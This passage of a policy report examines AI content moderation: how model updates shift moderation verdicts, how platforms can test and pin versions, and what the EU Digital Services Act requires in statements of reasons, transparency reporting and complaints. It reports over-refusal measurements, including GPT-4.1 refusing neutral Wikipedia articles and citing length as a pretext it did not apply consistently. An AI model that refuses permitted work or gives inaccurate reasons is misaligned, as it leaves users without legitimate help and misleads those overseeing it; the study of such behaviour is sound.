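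Finally, the developer can retire a model, which forces the platform to pick a successor. The platform is at least likely to notice this change. Jigsaw, for example, stopped handling new requests for access to Perspective in February 2026, ten months before the service's closing date.

Abraham and Bucknall examined nine AI companies, only two of which published a list showing which version each general model name currently points to. None of the nine tied its content policy to a particular model version, so a platform can't tell from these documents whether an update also changed the rules about harm.

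### What AI Watchman recorded

The fullest attempt to track such changes from outside is AI Watchman, which Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) describe in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. It repeatedly gives AI systems the same texts and records which texts they flag or refuse. The researchers took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and added 20 that Chinese censors heavily suppress. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia articles on these 421 topics, reasoning that if a system flagged or refused neutral encyclopedia text, the subject was probably the cause. In the summer of 2025 they tested OpenAI's moderation service every week, and GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek every two weeks.

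Only the moderation service is directly relevant to platforms, because its job is to judge text that someone else wrote. Its current version was very steady, flagging 89 or 90 of 3,774 items (about 2.4%) in every full run from late June to 1 September. (Some articles count more than once because they belong to several topics.) But an older version that OpenAI still offered, which the researchers dated to July 2024, flagged only 12 of the same items. A platform that moved from the old version to the new one would have seen about seven times as many flags on this material without changing anything else.

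Violence was the stated reason for about four in five flags. One flagged article described the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. Wikipedia articles are much longer than most posts, so a single grim paragraph may have been enough to get an article flagged. The increase in flags could be smaller or larger for ordinary posts.

The chatbot results are only indirect evidence about moderation, because the researchers measured how often each model refused to repeat an article word for word. GPT-5 refused 1.2% of the time, DeepSeek 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese, and GPT-4.1 3.9%.

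The drop in refusals from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 matches OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5 would refuse less, but it may have little to do with sensitive subjects. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the article's length, compared with about 5% of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, the rates are roughly 1.2% and 1.1%. Dai and colleagues doubt that length was the real reason, since GPT-4.1 refused one article on the Uyghurs as too long but repeated hundreds of longer ones. GPT-5 also tended to offer a summary or a version with passages removed, and the refusal rate doesn't count these answers unless they included an open refusal.

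### Israel and abortion

Two changes that OpenAI had not announced attracted the most attention. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% about a week later.

These percentages are based on only about ten articles per topic. GPT-5's increase was two articles, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", and the Israel increase was probably from two articles to six. The first GPT-4.1 run was also incomplete, covering 2,650 of the 3,774 items.

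To check whether chance could explain the abortion result, the researchers sent some articles to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated article. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although the regular test had recorded no refusal for that article. Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals probably did increase. The repeats show that GPT-4.1 was reluctant in September, but not that it was less reluctant in August, because nobody had repeated the test then and one run can easily miss an article that the model refuses three times in four.

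The researchers say the causes are conjecture. A possible ceasefire in Gaza was prominent in the news in late August, and on 3 September Texas legislators passed a bill against mailing abortion pills. OpenAI may have reacted to either, or may have changed something unrelated. Neither GPT-5 nor the moderation service became stricter on Israel, which would be odd if the company had adopted a new rule for all its products. A platform using the moderation service would not have noticed the change.

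### Political pressure on developers

Governments press developers over their models' output. In February 2025, soon after the change of administration in Washington, OpenAI revised its policies to prioritize "intellectual freedom". In July 2025, the Trump administration announced that the federal government would contract only for models that are "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral". Chinese law requires generated content to reflect "core socialist values".

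Such pressure could also affect a platform abroad that was not its target. If a developer retrains a model to win an American government contract and sells the same model to everyone, a forum in Norway gets the retrained version too. The Norwegian government had no part in the change, and the forum's moderators may not know about it.

It is much harder to show that this has occurred. The American order on ideological neutrality dates from 23 July 2025, in the middle of AI Watchman's run, and OpenAI's moderation service flagged the same share of articles before and after. That is little evidence about slower changes, since retraining a model takes longer than a few weeks. The gap between DeepSeek, which refused about 31% of articles on the topics Chinese censors suppress, and GPT-5, which refused 0.4%, is a difference between two companies at one time, not a change in either model. DeepSeek's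 handling of Taiwan is a better example of drift. In February 2025 it refused to repeat text from Wikipedia's article on the island, but by April it was answering with a passage that called Taiwan an "inalienable part of China".

The 2026 studies tested models only at single points in time. The Oversight Board's test in March found that models were more reluctant to mock governments that punish their critics, but it couldn't show whether this was new. Yu, Knox and Wang (2026), in *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, asked six models about books that Americans have tried to remove from schools and libraries, often because of sexual or LGBTQ themes. Across these and unchallenged books, the models refused in only 0.07% of cases. They added warnings 8 to 15 percentage points more often for challenged books, with the Chinese models in the middle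 of that range. Political pressure could therefore change how models treat a subject without changing how often they refuse. It is still unknown whether the American policy has changed how any model judges posts.

### The same texts, two versions

Researchers can measure drift directly by running the same posts through the old and new versions of a model. Published tests of this kind on moderation seem to be rare. Besides the two versions of OpenAI's service, the clearest case is Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues describe how other researchers rescored a well-known collection of text snippets with a later version of it. About 10,000 snippets went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, so the number of toxic snippets fell by 49%. A newspaper that automatically hid comments scored as toxic could have started showing many of them after the update. Some of the changes were presumably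 corrections, since Perspective had once scored "I am a gay man" as toxic.

Both of these tools are classifiers with their own categories. The nearest evidence on general-purpose models that apply a platform's written policy comes from other kinds of judging. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) gave successive models identical instructions for reviewing papers submitted to an AI conference. The share of papers rated acceptable, in a random sample of 183 submissions, fell by 52 percentage points between Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026) and Opus 5.5 (released that September), and no paper moved up. Two Gemini versions differed by 53 points. OpenAI's models were strict in every generation.

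Clearer instructions did not help. When Guo told the models that about 30% of papers are accepted and asked them to rate accordingly, the older Opus accepted 92% and the newer one 12%. Much of the difference came from what each version found in the papers. Guo removed the scores from both versions' critiques and had an OpenAI model rate them, and its acceptance rate was still 35 percentage points lower with the newer version's critiques. If moderation works similarly, a new version might find more possible violations in the same post, and an instruction to be lenient would not fully compensate.

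The two Opus versions ranked papers in a fairly similar order (correlation 0.73) and differed mainly in the cutoff they applied. A platform could therefore undo part of such a shift by moving its own threshold, but only if it asks the model for a score rather than just "violates" or "does not violate."

An update can make a model stricter or more lenient. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that all five version changes it tested shifted how severely models marked essays, but in no consistent direction, even within one company's models. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), an update to a small Mistral model replaced 59% of the research proposals in its top group, and the new version gave 93% of all proposals the same score. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), however, found no reliable difference in accuracy between successive models from the Chinese company MiniMax.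 Moderation decisions could still change after such an update, because two equally accurate versions can make mistakes on different posts.

### How to test before switching

*RADE* (2026) gives a simple measure that a platform could use:

D = share of test cases on which the old and new versions reach different outcomes

Suppose a platform keeps 1,000 borderline posts and runs both versions of the model on them. Each version removes 300 posts, so the removal rate is unchanged, but the new version removes 40 that the old one allowed and allows 40 that the old one removed. D is 80 out of 1,000, or 8%. Staff need to read those 80 posts, and some of the changes may be improvements.

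Part of that 8% will be noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which the same version of a model gave a different answer 2.8% or 7.0% of the time when asked again. The platform should therefore run the old version twice on the same posts. If the two runs differ on 3% of the posts, the update accounts for much of the 8%, but if they differ on 7%, the update may have changed very little.

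The choice of posts matters more than their number. Because most posts are harmless, a random sample would hide nearly all the drift. The look-alikes that Majumdar and colleagues included in ModerationBench are well suited to this test. Even with these, changes that affect small groups are easy to miss. If an update changes 1% of verdicts on posts containing a reclaimed slur, a platform needs about 300 such posts to have a 95% chance of seeing even one change, and one change would look like noise. *RADE* also recommends a second set of fresh posts, since a fixed collection won't contain this year's slang.

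Finding people to label the posts and read the changed verdicts is harder than paying for computing. Each AI Watchman run of GPT-5 cost between $150 and $210, even with thousands of long articles. Terms of service are another obstacle for outsiders who want to run such tests. In Abraham and Bucknall's study, six of the nine companies had terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way.

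### Staying on a fixed version

A platform can postpone the problem by requesting a dated version of a model instead of a general name such as "latest". All nine companies offer some versioned names. These make the model less likely to change, though perhaps not completely fixed. OpenAI says that changes to its infrastructure a few times a year can alter the output of an unchanged model, and Anthropic's promise of a fixed model does not cover its safety filters or default settings.

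Facchini tested one dated version of GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and again a year later, using exactly the same prompts. The model decided how much to invest in a start-up whose founder's name and university varied. The overall pattern of bias changed between the two runs. For example, French names had an advantage over white American ones in the first run but not in the second. A repeat five weeks later showed no detectable change. This is indirect evidence about moderation, and it is not very strong because no single effect passed the strictest test and the 2025 data don't record which model answered.

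Dated versions also expire. Facchini compared the notice that companies promise before retiring a model with the notice they gave.

| Company | Promised notice | Notice given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months (GPT-4.1) |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months (Mistral Large 2411) |
| Google | None stated for stable versions | 3.5 months (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Tested model still available |
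| Together AI, which hosts other companies' models | 2 to 3 weeks | Only a removal date published (DeepSeek-V3.1) |

OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. No public contract that Facchini read guaranteed a stable model or a notice period, though large customers may negotiate private terms. Three months is enough time for a platform to test a successor model and adjust its policy if it already has test posts ready, but it is not much time if the platform must first collect them.

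A platform that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has control over it, because nobody else can alter or withdraw its copy. The platform must then pay for the hardware and the people to maintain it. Renting the same model from a hosting company is cheaper, but the platform is less certain that the model will stay the same. Abraham and Bucknall found that Together AI published the numerical precision at which it ran one of OpenAI's open-weight models, while Groq did not. Lower precision can change a model's answers. Groq also automatically redirects requests for some older models to newer ones.

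### The cost of standing still

A frozen model learns nothing after its training ends, so it will miss later events and code words. Hartmann and colleagues accept that new slurs and coded language gave Jigsaw good reason to retrain Perspective, but object that it did so silently. Users can also keep reusing any wording they find that gets past a frozen model.

The platform can make up for some of this by listing new code words and their meanings in its policy, but the list will keep growing, and somebody has to notice each new term first. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes another method, in which the system stores past cases with their verdicts and decides each new post by a vote among sufficiently similar cases. Staff change the policy by relabelling cases while the underlying models stay fixed, and they could presumably add a new slur in the same way. But because the method relies on similarity,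 it may work poorly when one word reverses a sentence's meaning.

With better notice from vendors, platforms could accept updates without being surprised by them. Abraham and Bucknall propose that developers disclose any change to filters, standing instructions or the routing of requests, update their documentation when behaviour on a large set of test prompts moves past a threshold, and repeat their safety evaluations after bigger changes. They admit that companies might tune their models to the test prompts while behaviour drifts on other prompts. Facchini would have every response name the version that produced it, which would take developers little effort and let a platform see when its old test results stopped applying. With either kind of notice, a platform still wouldn't know which of its users' posts will now come down. The Digital Services Act governs what the platform must tell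 those users.

### Human teams drift too

Human reviewers aren't a stable alternative either. As staff turned over on Willner's outsourced teams, the rules they applied in practice kept changing. Reviewers also disagree with each other at any given time. Across more than 36,000 conference submissions, Guo found a correlation of only 0.20 between one reviewer's rating and the average of the other two. Moderators probably agree more than peer reviewers do, because they apply simpler rules, but a user whose post is removed in June still can't assume that the reviewer who allowed a similar post in March would have allowed this one.

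Reviewers leave one at a time and have different habits, so some of the changes in how they apply the rules cancel out. A new model version takes over every decision on the same day, and its shifts in the same direction add up, as they did with the conference papers. Reviewers may also mention that a rule has become confusing, while a model's verdicts arrive in the usual format with no sign of the problem.

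But drift is easier to measure in a model than in a team of human reviewers, because a platform can't reassemble last year's reviewers to compare them with this year's. While both versions of a model are still available, the platform can give them the same thousand posts and read every one on which they disagree.

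## What the Digital Services Act requires

When a platform removes a post in the European Union, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, generally requires it to tell the author why, whether a person or a model made the decision. The law refers only to "automated means", which covers both word filters and language models.

### Who has to comply

The DSA applies to intermediary services, which carry or store other people's information. Its definition of content moderation covers what these services do to posts, "whether automated or not". A forum that uses Google's Gemini to moderate posts is therefore responsible for what Gemini removes. Google has duties under the DSA to users of YouTube, its own platform, but not to the forum's users, because it only supplies the forum's model and doesn't host their posts.

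A platform's duties depend on its size. A small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. A very large online platform has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and a designation from the European Commission.

| Duty (article) | Small platform | Medium or large platform | Very large platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe moderation in the terms and enforce them fairly (14) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
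| Give the user a statement of reasons (17) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report on automation and error rates (15, 42) | No | Yearly | Every six months, by language |
| Send statements to a public database (24(5)) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Handle complaints and take part in outside dispute settlement (20, 21) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Assess and reduce risks, undergo audits, give access to data (34, 35, 37, 40) | No | No | Yes |

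The DSA's preamble suggests that a comment section can be a minor feature of a news site, in which case the site doesn't count as an online platform. Such a newspaper must still give its commenters a statement of reasons, but it doesn't have to send a copy to the database. Many newspapers that used Perspective and now need a replacement may be in this position.

### Telling users about the model

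Under Article 14, a platform's terms must describe any restrictions on what users post and the tools it uses to moderate, "including algorithmic decision-making, and human review". A platform that lets a language model judge posts therefore has to disclose this. It probably doesn't have to name the model, because "We use a large language model to review reported posts" describes a tool and the article does not mention names or versions.

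The platform must also inform users of any significant change to its terms. If a vendor replaces the model and the new one removes twice as many posts, the terms may still be accurate, in which case the platform does not have to tell users. A platform that named the model version in its terms would have to edit them at every update, which gives it a reason to keep the description vague. The preamble gives new rules about permitted content as an example of a significant change, but this also refers to changes to the terms. A critic could still argue that a stricter model changes the rules in substance.

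Article 14's enforcement requirement could limit built-in judgment more than the rest of the article. Platforms must apply their restrictions in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner" and with due regard to fundamental rights such as freedom of expression. These rights normally bind governments, not companies. *Using terms and conditions to apply fundamental rights to content moderation* argues that Article 14 can in principle make them apply between a platform and its users, if those who apply the article follow European and international human rights standards.

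This duty applies whatever the terms contain. If a rented model flags every reclaimed slur, as WildGuard did in Chance and Chang's test, a platform that enforces those verdicts without checking them would struggle to call its enforcement objective. It could not blame the vendor, because the duty is the platform's own. But the article does not specify how much testing counts as diligent, and a regulator would presumably expect less from a platform run by two volunteers than from Meta.

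### A removal under an unwritten norm

Suppose a medium-sized platform's terms ban "hateful conduct" without listing the groups they protect. The platform uses a rented model to judge whether reported posts are hateful, and the model removes a comment about boomers. In effect, the model has applied a norm against attacking generations that the terms do not contain. Article 17 requires the platform to refer to the "contractual ground relied on" and explain why the comment is incompatible with it.

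There is a good argument that the platform can't do this. It can easily cite the ban on hateful conduct, but an honest explanation would have to mention the norm about generations, which the user never agreed to. Article 14 requires platforms to set out their restrictions in clear and unambiguous language. If a platform can enforce only the restrictions in its terms, an unwritten norm is not a contractual ground.

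The words "relied on" cause another difficulty. Nobody at the platform decided that generations count. The reasons the model writes afterwards may not have led to its verdict, so the platform could give the user a ground that fits the removal but wasn't the basis for it.

The platform can reply that "hateful conduct" covers the comment. No terms can list every possible insult, and Article 17 requires a statement to be only as specific as "reasonably possible under the given circumstances". A human reviewer would also have to decide what "hateful" means. The platform could write, "Your comment wished death on older people, and we treat that as hateful conduct." The user could understand this and dispute it, for instance by explaining that "gone" meant moved away. On this view, it doesn't matter how the model reached its verdict, because the platform has adopted the explanation as its own.

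I find the reply convincing for this comment, but only if the platform applies its stated reason consistently. If it gives that reason one day and the next day leaves up a post hoping that Generation Z dies out, it has no norm about generations, only a decision with a reason added to it. A platform that applies the norm consistently knows its rule and can add it to the terms.

The reply fails when the terms are more detailed. Meta's policy protects age only in combination with another protected characteristic, so a platform with the same wording could not cite its hate speech rule against the comment. It would have to restore the comment or give a false reason. The reply also fails when the terms don't address the subject. If a forum for drug users has terms that don't restrict advice on safer doses, and a model removes such advice, the forum has no ground to cite. It could add a clause allowing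 it to remove "anything inappropriate", but that wording is hardly clear and unambiguous.

A platform with vague terms will usually find it easier to name a ground for a moderation decision than one with precise terms. Article 14 requires clear terms, so the size of this advantage depends largely on how strictly regulators enforce that requirement.

### What platforms write in their statements

Platforms above the small-enterprise limit must send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database run by the Commission. *Automated Transparency* (2024) describes this as revolutionary, because earlier reports gave only totals for periods of six months or more. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) reports that the database listed more than 4.7 billion statements on 16 November 2026.

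*Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023) explains that each entry in the database records whether automated means detected the content and whether the decision was not, partly or fully automated. According to Brandes, the platform's name and the flag for an automated decision are the only fields that identify who or what decided. There is no field for the model, its version or its developer, so a removal by a list of banned words looks the same as one by a language model with a long policy. Researchers therefore can't use the database to tell which platforms share a model, or whether a rise in removals followed a model update.

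The form has a field for explaining why the content broke the rule. Brandes examined 25 statements from 25 platforms, including Reddit, Pinterest and Airbnb, and found that 18 gave no such explanation in any free text. Fifteen of the 18 repeated the category, described the process or named no rule. The other three named a narrower rule but not what in the item had broken it. On a stricter reading, only one of the 25 gave a proper reason. That statement named two permissions that a browser extension requested but didn't use, so its maker could fix the problem. Another platform filled the required field for the facts of the case with "VIDE", French for "empty".

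The sample is small, and 23 of the statements come from a single day. A language model coded the statements, and Brandes checked the coding. Users may have received fuller explanations than the database shows. But if these entries are typical, the database would not reveal a removal under an unwritten norm, because an entry that contains only "hateful conduct" reads the same whether the platform had a rule about generations or the model supplied one.

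Some researchers use language models to fill this gap. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) maps the database's categories to platforms' terms, and *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) describes earlier systems that link statements to particular clauses. This can help a reader understand a removal, but it can't establish which ground the platform relied on, because these models only find a clause that fits.

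### Who decided, a person or a machine?

Even the automation flag is unreliable. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the database with the first transparency reports that follow a common EU template. The reports cover the second half of 2025, when the eight social networks studied submitted 630 million statements.

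TikTok marked 91% of its statements as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none that way, although their own reports describe extensive automation. Pinterest labelled 99% of its decisions as partly automated in the database but reported very high levels of full automation. X marked nearly all its decisions as not automated, which the researchers consider implausible because X made practically all of them on the day the content appeared.

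The two sources also differ on how much moderation took place. X reported taking 20.9 million actions on its own initiative under its terms, but the database contains none of them. YouTube reported about 30 million such actions outside advertising, compared with about 170,000 in the database. Trujillo and colleagues can't tell which source is more accurate. Part of the confusion may be over definitions. If a model decides and an employee approves the results in bulk, one company might call this partly automated and another fully automated. Adding a field for the model's name would be of limited use until platforms fill in the existing fields consistently.

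### Error rates that can't be compared

Article 15 requires platforms to describe their automated tools, state what each is for, and give indicators of accuracy and the possible rate of error. Platforms report accuracy, precision and recall in the common template. Accuracy here means the share of all decisions that are correct, including decisions to leave harmless posts alone.

The three figures together reveal something about how each platform tested its tools. Let A be accuracy, P precision, R recall, and v the share of test items that broke the rules. The missed violations make up (1 − R)v of all items, and the false alarms make up Rv(1 − P)/P. Together these are all the errors, or 1 − A, so:

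v = (1 − A) ÷ [(1 − R) + R(1 − P)/P]

The first three columns of figures in the table come from Trujillo and colleagues, rounded in places. The last applies the formula.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | About 1% or less |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | Under 2% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | 1% |
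| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 74% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | 75% |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 145%, which is impossible |

The last column assumes that each platform measured all three figures on the same items. Snapchat can't have done so, and others may also have averaged results from several systems. Even so, the platforms almost certainly measured different things. YouTube's figures fit a test on ordinary content in which its tools caught about one in 670 violations. A tool that never flagged anything would have had the same accuracy, about 98.9%. TikTok's figures fit a test on content already suspected of breaking the rules. Removing everything in such a set would have been right 96% of the time, more often than TikTok's tools were.

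Facebook's tools have an accuracy of 1.00 but missed nearly half the violations, so the accuracy figure alone is misleading. TikTok's high precision is also a poor measure of how often its tools remove innocent videos, because its test apparently contained few of them.

The overall figures don't separate one model from another either. Facebook's figures may combine language models with much older tools, so readers can't use them to check Meta's claim that its newer systems make fewer mistakes than people.

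Article 42 also requires very large platforms to break down their accuracy figures by official EU language. Facebook and Instagram did so for all 24 languages, and X for seven. TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither breakdown. Snapchat explained that it generally doesn't track the language of its content. Country figures are a poor substitute for language figures, because an average for Spain can hide that a model handles Spanish well but fails in other languages people post in there.

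### Risk assessments and audits

Very large platforms must assess, at least once a year, the risks their services pose to matters such as freedom of expression, non-discrimination and elections. Article 34 requires them to consider their moderation systems and differences between regions and languages. If a moderation model keeps removing one group's jokes, the assessment should cover that. Article 35 requires platforms to take reasonable measures against these risks, which can include testing the model or changing how they moderate.

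A platform must also assess the risks before it introduces a function "likely to have a critical impact" on them. Handing half of all human review requests to language models could well meet this test. It is less clear whether replacing one language model with another would, because the platform could argue that it is only improving an existing function. Guo's results for conference papers suggest that changing the model can matter a great deal.

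Each company assesses only its own service, even when several share a model. If five platforms rent one model and all remove the same joke, each can describe its own error rate as modest, and none has to assess the effect on an author who can't post the joke anywhere. National regulators and the Commission publish a yearly report on the most common risks through the European Board for Digital Services. They could use it to identify a shared model as a problem, but only if the platforms disclose which models they use.

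Independent auditors check compliance with these duties every year, including those on terms and statements of reasons. An auditor could take a few hundred removals, ask the platform's staff for the contractual ground of each, and measure how often they agree. Article 40 lets regulators ask a very large platform to explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithms, and gives approved researchers access to data for studying risks.

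A platform that rents its model can show an auditor its prompt, its threshold and its own tests, but it knows only what the developer chose to share about the model's training. Under the DSA, an audit report must explain which elements the auditor couldn't examine, and a platform can ask to amend a researcher's request if it doesn't have the data. These provisions are reasonable, since a platform can't hand over what it doesn't have, but they mean that the developer's choices may go unexamined. Meta would have less of an excuse for not providing training information about its own model than about Gemini, which Google developed.

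### ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated Reddit and Roblox as very large online platforms and ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Reddit had declared 57.2 million monthly EU users, Roblox 46.6 million and ChatGPT 159.1 million, according to Rijo (2026) in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*. The Commission now lists 28 such services. The three new ones must meet the extra duties by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

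*EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under additional regulatory requirements* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT because it answers users' questions, partly by searching the web. OpenAI will therefore have to assess ChatGPT's risks. Platforms also use OpenAI's models to moderate, but the designation doesn't cover its moderation service or the copies of gpt-oss-safeguard that platforms run themselves, so it doesn't help a forum whose posts an OpenAI model removes.

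Reddit's designation matters more for moderation. Reddit will have to assess its AI-based Rules Hub, among other systems, and submit it to audit. Article 17 gives users the right to a statement of reasons when their content is removed for breaking the provider's own terms, which the DSA defines as all clauses that govern the contract between the provider and its users, whatever their name or form. The auditors may have to decide whether a rule such as "be civil", written by a volunteer, is such a clause. If it is, Reddit needs to be able to explain why a particular comment was uncivil; otherwise, users could lose the right to a statement of reasons in the cases where the written rule is least detailed.

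### What developers must tell platforms

The developer's duties come from a different law, the EU's AI Act of 2024. Article 53 requires companies that offer general-purpose models to give businesses that build AI systems with them enough documentation to understand what the models can and can't do. The documentation must include the tasks the model is meant for, its acceptable uses, its release date, its size and design, the technical requirements for using it, and the type and origin of its training data.

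None of these items covers how the model interprets "hateful". A platform could argue that a tendency to flag reclaimed slurs is a limitation the developer should disclose, but a developer that never tested for it would have nothing to disclose. Developers must also give regulators a separate set of documents on request, including the main design choices, the reasons for them, and what the model was designed to optimise for. That is much closer to what a platform would want to know, but the platform has no right to see it. Developers of free and open-source models do not have to supply either set of documents unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

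The AI Act gives some people affected by AI-based decisions a right to an explanation, which, as Brandes notes, includes the "role of the AI system" in the decision. But the right applies only to uses that the law classes as high-risk, and ordinary moderation of posts is not one of them. Users who want to know why a platform removed their post must rely on the DSA.

### The platforms with the fewest duties

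The DSA places the fewest requirements on the platforms that are most likely to rent a model and use it unmodified. A forum run by two volunteers must mention the model in its terms, and must explain a removal to the user if it has their contact details. It doesn't have to measure the model's errors or send these explanations to the database, so an outsider who suspects that the model treats a dialect as abuse has no data to test this with.

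The exemptions exist to avoid disproportionate burdens, which makes sense for each forum considered separately. A small forum that wrongly removes ten posts a month does little harm, and it might close if it had to pay for an audit. But when thousands of small forums use the same few models, their wrongful removals could add up to as many as a large platform's, and no law requires anyone to count them.

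Extending the duties to small forums would work poorly, since most couldn't carry out a meaningful test. It would be cheaper to require a developer that sells a model for moderation to publish the model's error rates by language and type of content. Every forum that uses the model could then rely on the same tests, although they couldn't cover each forum's own rules. Neither the DSA nor the AI Act requires developers to publish these error rates.

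### Who enforces the rules

Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act* that the Commission supervises very large platforms and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover, while national authorities supervise the rest. The Commission can also accept binding commitments instead of fining a platform. In December 2025, it found for the first time that a platform had broken the rules, and fined X €120 million over misleading verification badges, the platform's advertising archive and researchers' access to public data. The decision did not address whether a platform can name the ground for a removal that a model decided.

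A case about lawful posts removed under a norm that nobody wrote may not come soon. In November 2026 the European Board for Digital Services (2026) set its three thematic priorities for the following year: the protection of minors, consumer protection and illegal content, and trust in the information people find online. Such a case fits none of these well, although the Board also stresses freedom of expression.

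According to Peers, EU case law has not yet settled whether individuals can sue a platform for breaching the DSA. Users can still challenge a removal under national law, and the user who posted the comment about boomers could then ask the judge which part of the terms the comment broke.

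## Can users contest a model's judgment?

Few people will sue over one comment, but the DSA gives them cheaper ways to object. Suppose the comment about boomers appeared on Facebook in Belgium, and a model removed it as hateful conduct. Its author can read the explanation, complain to Meta, take the dispute to an outside body, appeal to the Oversight Board, or go to court.

| Stage | Who decides | Text they apply | Does the developer take part? |
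|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of reasons | Usually the system that removed the post | The clause the platform cites | No |
| Internal complaint (Article 20) | The platform's staff, often with automated help | The platform's rules and internal guidance | No |
| Out-of-court dispute body (Article 21) | Outside reviewers | The platform's rules or, at some bodies, the law | No |
| Oversight Board (Meta only) | Board members | Meta's rules and values, and human rights law | Yes, if the model is Meta's own |
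| Court | A judge | The user's contract with the platform, and the law | Only if a party or the judge brings it in |

When Meta uses its own model, Muse Spark, it takes part at every stage, but the developer of a rented model can stay out of all of them. Wisniak warns that this blurs responsibility, because a company that used to correct its own model now depends on a supplier to make corrections. The DSA holds the platform responsible but gives it no power over the supplier.

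### Complaining to the platform

Article 20 requires all but small platforms to accept complaints, free of charge, for at least six months after they remove a post, reduce its visibility or suspend an account. Someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up. If a complaint gives sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. Otherwise it must explain why it is keeping the decision and tell the user about out-of-court dispute bodies.

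Under the DSA, qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not take those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means". A model can therefore remove a comment without human involvement, but a person must take part in any decision to reject the author's complaint.

Until now, Meta's users have had little opportunity to argue their case. In preliminary findings in October 2025, the Commission criticised how Facebook and Instagram let people report posts and contest decisions. According to *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, 2026), one objection was that users could not attach documents, such as proof that they owned a Facebook page.

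On 30 November 2026 the European Commission made Meta's promised changes legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Users who contest a decision will be able to explain their complaint in a text field and attach up to three files. Reporting a post will take two clicks instead of 11 to 20. By making these commitments, Meta avoided a possible fine.

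The text field finally lets the person who wrote the comment about boomers explain that "gone" meant moved away. The commitments change what users can send, but critics want to know what Meta will do with it. Martha Dimitratou of Repro Uncensored, an organisation that tracks online censorship, told Ströbele Romero that Meta should explain who examines the evidence and how much of that work it automates. She also wants deadlines for lifting wrongful suspensions. Her organisation documented more than 700 cases across Europe in 2026, over 360 of them in EU countries, and account holders said their attempts to get redress under the DSA were largely unsuccessful. People brought these cases to a campaign group, so they don't show how often complaints fail in general.

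The Commission told Ströbele Romero that accepting the commitments did not mean it had found Meta's reporting system fully compliant. It could open new proceedings, but has none pending on Meta's moderation or complaint handling.

Meta employees have described problems that a text field won't solve. According to Harrison Dupré, employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half of their former size, and one had tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Users also found it harder than before to get a bad decision corrected. One employee said that even people who know someone at Meta struggle to reach anyone who can help, especially with a nuanced case.

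Meta rejected the description. It said that everyone is subject to the same rules, called claims of politically motivated enforcement "baseless", and pointed to its test results and to users' ability to appeal. The test results concern first decisions, so they aren't evidence against the complaint about corrections. The employees are anonymous and may have seen only part of a very large operation. Meta could settle much of the dispute by publishing how long complaints take and how often a person reverses a model's decision. Constantin reports that users can often contest a wrongful ban only through more AI, although Meta promised in March to keep people involved in appeals against disabled accounts.

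### When the reviewer has already seen the verdict

Even when a person decides every complaint, the outcome can still match the model's judgment every time. The reviewer sees the comment alongside the model's verdict, such as "hateful conduct", and a fluent explanation for it, and has perhaps half a minute to decide whether to disagree.

Experiments in other fields suggest that many reviewers won't overrule a model when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell less among very experienced radiologists, from 82% to 46%.

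In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law school admission questions with an AI system's help. People who also saw the system's explanations accepted its recommendations more often, whether right or wrong. If the same happens in moderation, a platform that shows reviewers the model's reasons will uphold more of its mistakes.

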